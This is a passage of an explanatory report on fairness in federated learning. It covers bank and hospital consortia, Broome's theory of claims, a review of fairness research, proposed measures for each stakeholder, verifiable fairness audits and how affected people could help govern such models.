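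| Bank | Wrongly blocked, alone | Wrongly blocked, together | Change in value | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 16,000 | −$40,000 | receives $57,600 | $17,600 |
| B | 7,200 | 3,000 | +$42,000 | pays $38,700 | $3,300 |
| C | 3,000 | 1,000 | +$20,000 | pays $18,900 | $1,100 |

The net gains are in the ratio 80:15:5. Under this arrangement, every bank has the same error rate, both groups have the same error rate, each bank gains in exact proportion to its data, and every bank is better off than it would be alone. The arrangement meets all three definitions, which is further proof that they are compatible in principle.

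The arrangement still has two weaknesses. C must hand over nearly everything it saves, and a small bank may not have the cash. The compensation also goes to A when it should go to A's customers, who have 4,000 more honest payments blocked than if A had trained alone. None of the three definitions requires A to pass any of the money on to them.

The banks would also have little reason to choose this arrangement. The lowest-error model would save them $86,000 instead of $22,000, and they could use payments to divide that sum however they liked. Payments can thus resolve the conflict between the banks, but the model they would most easily agree on blocks minority customers five times as often. Someone outside the bargain would have to insist on group fairness, or the banks would have to give up $64,000 for it voluntarily. The project would detect the bargain's effect on customers only if it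 also checked each group's error rates.

### One principle behind all three

In 1990, the philosopher John Broome proposed a theory of fairness that might unite the three definitions. Its central principle is that "fairness requires that claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A claim, in Broome's sense, is a reason to give someone a good, where giving it is a duty owed to that person. Claims can come from needs, rights, debts of gratitude or other sources. A doctor who treats two equally ill patients differently because one is a friend violates the principle, because friendship does not strengthen a claim to treatment.

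Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a class of mathematically incompatible group criteria are all versions of Broome's principle. On his reading, the criteria share an account of what fairness is but differ in what they count as giving a person a claim to the good that the algorithm allocates.

The same idea applies to the three banks. If every bank has an equal claim to an accurate model because it is a member, the banks' error rates should be equal. If every honest customer has an equal claim to have payments go through, error rates should be equal across the groups. If a bank's claim grows with the data it supplies, larger contributors should get more. Donahue and Kleinberg's distinction between a poor hospital and one that made less effort also depends on the source of a hospital's claim.

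This principle may well be the best account of what the three definitions have in common. It isn't enough for a consortium to choose a model, because it supports the equal-banks model, the equal-groups model or reward by data size, depending on whose claims count and why. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* defends Broome's theory but acknowledges that it doesn't fully explain where claims come from or what they are claims to. In Piller's example of scarce life-saving treatment, the young have a stronger claim than the old if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical attention. A consortium faces the same kind of question about whether a large bank has a claim to a better model, to money, or merely to a result no worse than it could get alone.

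Broome's principle also permits levelling down. If everyone's claims are equal, a model that blocked half of all honest payments in both groups would be perfectly fair, because the principle concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Broome accepts this and adds a general moral requirement, separate from fairness, that claims should be satisfied. On Piller's account, this requirement allows weighing, so satisfying more claims is better. In the bank case it would favour the lowest-error model. So even in Broome's theory someone has to weigh fairness against another value, much as a project has to weigh equality between groups against the number of payments blocked.

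Bank A's complaint about the equal-groups model doesn't fit the principle either. A compares its result with what it would have had alone, not with the results at B and C. According to *To be fair claims have amounts and strengths*, several later philosophers have argued that an account of fairness should include non-comparative claims as well. The theory would then cover A's complaint, but it would need a second component to do so.

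Using group error rates to apply Broome's principle to individuals raises a further difficulty. Holm relies on the idea that when two groups have the same error rate, their members have the same chance of an error. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), replies that this is usually false. A typical bank model always gives the same answer when given the same payment details, so the chance that it will block a particular payment is effectively either zero or one, even if the error rate for the customer's group is 2%.

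Castro would instead ask whether the model's answer depends on the wrong kind of fact about a person. One test is whether the bank would still have blocked a payment if the customer had belonged to a different group and everything in their life that group membership affects had changed accordingly. A model could pass this test with unequal error rates or fail it with equal ones, so applying Broome's principle this way gives the consortium another thing to measure.

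Castro also observes that people often have claims of different strength to the same good, which equal error rates do not reflect. If the bank blocks a customer's rent payment, the customer may face eviction, while a customer whose cinema ticket purchase is blocked misses a film, yet both mistakes count equally in the 2% rate.

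## What an evaluation covering every stakeholder would include

Most evaluations in federated learning use data that contain no payments, so they cannot show the difference between blocking a rent payment and blocking a cinema ticket. Taik and colleagues found this in a review of 121 papers on fairness and bias in the field, published up to December 2024. They searched DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and included networking and economics venues as well as machine-learning ones. They excluded duplicates, papers in predatory journals, and paywalled papers their institutions could not access. For each paper, they recorded the motivation, the definition of fairness, the stakeholders, the stage of the project that the method changed, and the datasets.

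Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from a specific field. Most divided a standard dataset of digits, photographs or census records among simulated clients. Many cited hospitals or banks as motivation but created differences between clients by rotating images or giving some clients fewer pictures of one category. Of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness, only five started from a real use case. Few papers in the review considered several kinds of fairness at once, and most of those studied how privacy techniques affect performance and group fairness, not how the fairness aims affect each other.

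Taik and colleagues sorted the papers by hand, and they acknowledge that the categories overlap and that the sorting involved interpretation. At least two teams, Cui and colleagues and Su and colleagues, had combined performance fairness with group fairness by 2023. But another team's count would have to differ a great deal to change the overall conclusion.

### More realistic data

Taik and colleagues name two collections that come closer to real conditions. FLamby contains healthcare datasets for cross-silo projects. Folktables draws on the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and researchers often treat each state as a client. One of its tasks is to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) lists about 1.66 million records for that task and 3.24 million for an employment task, which is enough to run separate tests even in many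 small states.

In these data, populations differ realistically between clients. But the clients are states rather than lenders, and a wrong prediction of a survey respondent's income has no effect on that person. The survey also covers only the United States. Salazar and colleagues call for data from actual hospitals and financial institutions, which would also capture differences in how they keep records.

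A simpler improvement is to use datasets in which the clients' biases differ. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) provides software for building such datasets and measuring fairness at each client.

### From decisions to harms

Better data would not tell a project what to measure. For that, Taik and colleagues propose a framework that goes through the seven stages of a project and asks at each one who could be harmed and how. It links the decisions made at a stage to a bias, and the bias to one or more of five kinds of harm:

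- Quality-of-service harm: the model works worse for some clients.
- Allocative harm: loans, treatment or rewards go to the wrong people or institutions.
- Representational harm: the model reinforces a stereotype or marginalises a group.
- Privacy harm: protection fails, or its costs fall mainly on some clients.
- Reputational harm: a security filter treats an honest client as an attacker.

Choosing a large model at the start can exclude clients with weak computers, which Taik and colleagues call participation bias. The finished model then reflects the clients that could run it and works less well for people served by the excluded clients. The later averaging step would not reveal the cause, so Taik and colleagues object to methods that repair only one stage. Most methods in the papers they reviewed changed client selection or aggregation, and very few addressed problem formulation or evaluation.

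Taik and colleagues have not tested the framework on a deployed project, so it is unclear whether it would find harms that ordinary testing misses, or how much work it would take. It also consists mainly of questions, such as whether excluding an honest client does more harm than missing an attacker. A consortium would have to turn each question into something it can measure.

### A measure for each harm

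The table below attempts this for banks and hospitals. It uses the stakeholders described at the beginning and adds institutions that never joined.

| Stakeholder | Possible harm | Measure | Who can compute it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member institution | A worse model than it could train alone | Error of both models on the same test records | The institution | Evaluation |
| Member institution | Too little reward for useful data | Contribution to accuracy and to worst-group error, with the variation between runs | Server's operator, using a test set with group labels | Rewards |
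| Member with unusual data | Exclusion as a suspected attacker | Share of its updates that the filter rejects | Operator | Aggregation |
| Institution outside the project | No influence on a model it may later buy | Record of invitations, refusals and withdrawals | Operator, checked by a regulator | Client selection |
| Customers or patients | More mistakes for one group | Error rates by group, at each institution and pooled | Each institution for its own; operator or auditor for the total | Evaluation and deployment |
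| Customers or patients | A harmful final decision | Decisions, successful appeals and severity of harm, by group | The institution | Deployment |
| People in small groups | Extra mistakes caused by privacy noise | Error rates by group at two or more noise levels | Institutions, in a trial run | Local training |
| Staff | Blame for mistakes they could not detect | How often staff overrule the model, and how often they are right | The institution | Deployment |
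| Server's operator | Loss of the members' trust | Departures, disputes and failed checks of its calculations | Outside auditor | Every round |
| Regulator | No way to check a decision | Whether an auditor can reproduce the published figures | Outside auditor | Evaluation and deployment |

No single party can fill in the whole table. Each institution knows its customers and their outcomes, while the operator knows whose updates it used. Calculating a group gap across all the institutions requires both, so before training starts, the members have to agree on what to count and whom to send the counts to.

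For two groups, an auditor can calculate demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity from eight counts per institution, one for each combination of group, prediction and true outcome. The auditor can do this for each institution and for the whole federation. A lender's counts will lack the true outcomes for applicants it refused.

Each client's contribution needs at least two scores, one for its effect on accuracy and one for its effect on the group gap, because Pejo found almost no relationship between these effects. The operator should also repeat the calculation to check that each score is stable.

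### The comparison with training alone

An institution that has trained its own model as a baseline can compare it with the shared model using one ratio, which *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) calls the "federation gain". This is the worst-case error of the best method that uses only the client's data, divided by the client's error in the federation. In practice, a bank could use measured errors instead. If its own model misjudges 6% of payments and the shared model misjudges 4%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that the bank loses accuracy by joining.

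*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared personalised federated models with separately trained ones at 25 health centres. It used ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. The average ROC-AUC was 0.845 for the separately trained models and 0.872 for the personalised federated models, the same as for a model trained on pooled data. Federated training improved results at 24 centres, and those with the weakest separately trained models gained most. The standard deviation between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020.

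*FedIncome* (2026) made a similar comparison for income estimates in digital lending, with 50 states as clients. It tested both kinds of model on the same records, including some from after the training period. The average gain was positive for small, medium and large clients, and largest for those with the least data.

These results make it more plausible that a federation can benefit nearly all its members, but they are averages over each client's population and don't show gaps between groups within it. Accuracy and group gaps can rise together, as they did in Chang and Shokri's income task, so each client should also compare its group gaps with and without the federation. The evaluation should also examine the health centre that did not improve. One exception in 25 could be chance, but it could also be the centre whose patients differ most from those at the other centres.

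### Who never took part

Participation fairness concerns whether under-represented or never-represented clients are included in training. Taik and colleagues treat it as a fourth definition alongside performance, group and collaborative fairness. It matters most in projects with thousands of phones, where the server can use only a few in each round. Selection rules designed for speed favour powerful devices with good connections. Rules that favour large datasets may do little better, because a large dataset can be repetitive.

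One definition of fairness requires an equal chance of selection for every client. Another requires a minimum number of rounds for each client. If the server has too little information about individual clients, it can apply the same idea to regions or languages. Under any of these rules, a project should count the updates that reach the model, not the invitations. Suppose a server invites a rural clinic to 50 of 100 rounds and discards 40 of its updates because they arrive late. The clinic would meet a 50-round minimum if invitations were counted, but it would influence the model in only 10 rounds.

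More participation isn't always better for the client. A model can memorise some of its training data, so frequent participation can expose more of a client's records.

Among banks and hospitals, most exclusion happens before training starts, when institutions choose their partners or decline to join. A consortium should therefore record whom it approached, who declined and why. If it plans to sell the model to other hospitals, it should also compare their patients with the members' patients. Otherwise a model could pass every test at four academic centres and fail at a rural hospital that had no part in building it.

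### Who pays for privacy and security

Many projects protect records with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. Formally, if two datasets D and D′ differ in one record, a training method M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O]

for every set of possible outputs O. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and engineers usually achieve it by adding more random noise. A pattern that appears in 10,000 records will probably survive that noise, while one that appears in 50 may not. This is one reason why, as Taik and colleagues report, differential privacy tends to reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups and for clients with small or unusual datasets.

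Attack filters can disadvantage the same clients. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* describes two common filters: Krum, which discards models far from their nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values. The paper says that privacy noise also disproportionately harms clients far from the common model, so using noise as a gentler defence against attacks may affect these clients in much the same way as rejecting their models.

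A consortium can measure how much noise raises error by training the model at two noise levels and comparing the error rates for each client and group. It also needs to know what share of each client's updates the filter rejects. If 20 hospitals send equal numbers of updates and the filter rejects 2% overall, it could be rejecting 2% of each hospital's updates, or 40% of one hospital's and none of the others'. A rejection rate alone cannot show whether the rejected hospital was honest. The operator could first test the filter on clients whose data an auditor has checked, so that every rejection is a false alarm, and give rejected members a way to appeal.

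### Four scores and one total

*Federated Fairness Analytics* is one of the few attempts to measure several kinds of fairness together. It gives a project four scores, each meant to range from 0 to 1. In the formulas, J is Jain's index, which equals 1 when all its inputs are equal, and sₙ is client n's Shapley value.

- Individual fairness is J(xₙ/sₙ), where xₙ is the client's accuracy after it has trained the model further on its own data.
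- Protected group fairness starts from a score for each client and attribute: E = |1 − Σ [P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y)]|, summed over y = 0 and y = 1. Each client's scores are averaged over attributes, and the server takes the median client.
- Incentive fairness is J(rₙ/sₙ), where the reward rₙ is usually the accuracy of the model as the client receives it.
- Orchestrator fairness is the clients' average accuracy, on the view that the server's operator deserves a good model in return for its work.

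The total is a weighted sum of the four, with equal weights unless the project chooses others. The paper suggests 0.8 as an acceptable total.

The researchers calculated these scores for 24 simulated settings. They used federated averaging, Ditto and q-FedAvg (a training algorithm for q-FFL) on photographs, handwritten characters and internet traffic, with data that was either similar or different across clients. Only three settings reached 0.8, all with ten clients that held similar photographs. When the ten clients held different mixes of photographs, the total was 0.49 under federated averaging, 0.52 under Ditto and 0.65 under q-FedAvg. The "protected groups" were image categories, digits and anomalous traffic, so the experiments do not show how the scores behave with groups of people.

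As printed, the group score also adds two gaps that can have opposite signs. If a model approves 30 percentage points more of one group's good borrowers and 30 points fewer of its bad ones, the gaps cancel and the client scores a perfect 1. If both rates are 20 points lower for that group, the score is 1.4, above the supposed maximum. Taking the absolute value of each gap would stop the cancelling. The median can hide problems too, because the experiments used five clients per round, and two of them could score zero without changing a median of 1.

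Adding up the scores conceals still more. Here are two invented projects with equal weights:

| Project | Individual | Group | Incentive | Orchestrator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| Q | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.825 |

Both projects pass the 0.8 threshold, although project Q treats demographic groups far less equally. Half the total also depends on matching results to contributions, and none of the four scores measures equal performance itself. If two clients contribute 1 and 3 and both get 90% accuracy, their individual fairness is only 0.8, even though the result is perfectly fair by the standard of performance fairness.

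*Benchmarking Mutual Information-based Loss Functions in Federated Learning* (S, Chothani and colleagues, 2025) contains a mild case of the same problem. The researchers used the four scores to test new training losses on photographs. With federated averaging and dissimilar clients, one new loss had a better total than the standard loss but slightly worse group fairness. Readers could see this only because the researchers also published the separate scores. A consortium that wants a total should publish the separate scores too and state its weights.

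### Missing labels, small samples and gaming

*Federated Fairness Analytics* assumes that clients and the server know which people belong to each protected group. An institution without such records could ask some customers to volunteer the information for testing only. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the result would still be more useful than no test.

Small samples are harder to overcome. To measure the gap in approval rates between two groups to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a bank needs about 770 people in each group if approval rates are near 50%. To test equal opportunity, it needs about 770 people in each group who would repay. To compare four groups defined by both sex and race, it needs about 3,100 people in total.

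A small institution can collect results over a longer period, or combine its counts with those of similar institutions and say so. It should also publish the margin of error.

Institutions may also improve their scores without improving the model, as a bank could by leaving difficult cases out of its test data. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* measures this risk with a manipulability index, the largest gain in score a client can get for each unit of harm to the model's real usefulness. It also defines a "price of gaming", the usefulness lost when a given share of clients behave this way.

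The paper recommends combining public tests with private ones, so that clients cannot prepare for every question, and auditing the clients with the most opportunity to cheat. Its method for dividing a limited audit budget achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result under the paper's assumptions. The evidence comes from simulations and a small experiment with clothing images. Real banks might find ways to cheat that the simulations left out.

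### Checking results without seeing the records

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust the operator. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, describe a way to calculate a pooled group gap without revealing any hospital's figures:

1. Each hospital counts its patients in every combination of group and prediction, which gives four numbers.
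2. It adds random noise to the numbers and encrypts them.
3. The server adds up the encrypted numbers without being able to read them.
4. A set number of hospitals together decrypt the totals and calculate the gap in demographic parity.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted death within 48 hours, using intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals. When they fed the measured gap between white and non-white patients back into training, it fell from 23.1 percentage points under federated averaging to 3.1, while ROC-AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.857. When each hospital corrected only its own gap, the pooled gap was 14.2 points. One check with 100 participants took about three minutes, compared with 25 hours for a simpler encrypted method.

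Demographic parity is a questionable aim for this task, because a group with more severe illness should get more warnings. The method also reduced the violation of equalised odds from 18.7 points to 3.4, which is better evidence that it helped patients. Ali and colleagues say that stakeholders, not engineers alone, should choose the measure.

The method verifies less than the word "verifiable" suggests. To catch false reports, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But the proof shows only that each count lies between zero and the hospital's number of records. A hospital with 1,000 patients that should report 200 could report 300 and pass. The method also relies on a partly trusted coordinator and an honest majority of participants.

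Small groups are again hard to measure accurately. At ε = 0.5 for a single check, the noise from 30 hospitals would give each total a standard deviation of about 15. That would barely change the measured rate for a group of 10,000 patients, but it would typically shift the rate for a group of 100 by more than 10 percentage points.

*ZKP-FedEval* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the results that clients calculate on their own test data. These proofs can show that a client did the arithmetic correctly, but the result is still misleading if the client carefully selected which patients to include in its test data. An auditor would have to check how the client chose those records.

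*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) provides proofs that the server applied its attack filter as stated and combined the accepted updates correctly. The proofs hide which clients the filter rejected and how many. This protects a rejected client's reputation, but outsiders cannot tell whether the filter keeps excluding the same small hospital. Like Xu and Lyu's scheme, the filter penalises updates that point in an unusual direction, so it can exclude honest clients even when it follows its rule exactly. The consortium would need a confidential record of rejections for an auditor to examine.

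### Choosing among equally accurate models

Retraining a model from a different random start can produce one that is just as accurate but makes different decisions about individuals. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) ask what "just as accurate" should mean when there are several clients.

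In one example, three clients have 1,000, 500 and 500 records. The accuracy of two models differs by 0.1 percentage points at the first two clients and by 0.3 at the third, and the project treats differences of up to 0.2 as unimportant. The weighted average difference is 0.15, so the models are equally good by a global standard. The models also qualify as equally good if the project requires two-thirds of clients to agree, but not if it requires every client to agree. Each client can also apply the standard alone and keep its own list of acceptable models.

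Heilmann and colleagues trained 400 candidate models for each of their main settings, including one with Dutch census records and one with folktables. They then examined 50 globally similar models at each of five clients. The gap between women and men varied from model to model, and often differed between a client and the federation as a whole. On the Dutch data, a client's fairest model was usually almost as accurate as its most accurate one, but at one client it was the least accurate.

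A consortium that keeps only the model with the highest average accuracy may therefore pass over a fairer one that is almost as accurate. It should choose the model on one set of test records and report the gap on another, because the best of 50 models on a small sample may have scored best by chance. The search also takes a lot of computation. Heilmann and colleagues limited this by using very small networks, and few hospitals could train a large image model 400 times.

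Even a handful of equally accurate models would also be enough to measure "ambiguity", the share of people for whom at least one of them disagrees with the main model. Each bank can calculate this locally, and the server can average the results, weighting each bank by size. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one approves it, the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice of model, so the applicant has a strong case for review by a person.

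### Who sets the priorities

Even with all these figures, someone has to decide how large a group gap is acceptable and how much accuracy to give up to reduce it, and the answer depends on who decides. If votes are weighted by the amount of data each bank holds, the largest bank decides. If each institution has one vote, small banks gain influence but customers still have none. In the earlier three-bank case, the banks could save the most money by choosing a model that blocked minority customers five times as often.

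The institutions could reasonably decide how to share rewards, since they bear the costs of collaborating, while regulators set minimum standards that members cannot bargain away. Within those standards, people affected by the model should help decide which mistakes matter most and how the consortium responds to them. The contracts that already govern these projects are the obvious place to write down these powers.

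Taik and colleagues recommend involving clients, specialists and affected communities, but they do not describe a federated project that has done so. These groups would have to be involved before training begins. In the Cancer AI Alliance's bone metastasis project, for instance, patients could help decide how many people should receive unnecessary radiation to prevent one spinal injury. Doctors can estimate how often each outcome occurs, but patients know more about what it is like to live with that outcome. A patient panel can do little more than comment on the result once engineers have built that choice into the model and its cut-off.

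The panel would need people from the groups with the highest error rates and from places whose hospitals did not join the federation. Members should be paid for their time and given results they can use, such as the number of missed cases per 1,000 patients instead of Jain's index. They will sometimes disagree, because a lower error rate for one group may mean a higher one for another. The panel therefore needs a voting rule and should publish the reasons for its decisions.

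Local and global fairness also require different panels. Patients at one hospital are well placed to question a gap there, but only a panel for the whole consortium would see a gap that appears when the hospitals combine their figures. Each panel needs access to the relevant results after deployment. It also needs the power to require retraining or suspend the model, because the institutions could otherwise consult patients and then ignore them.
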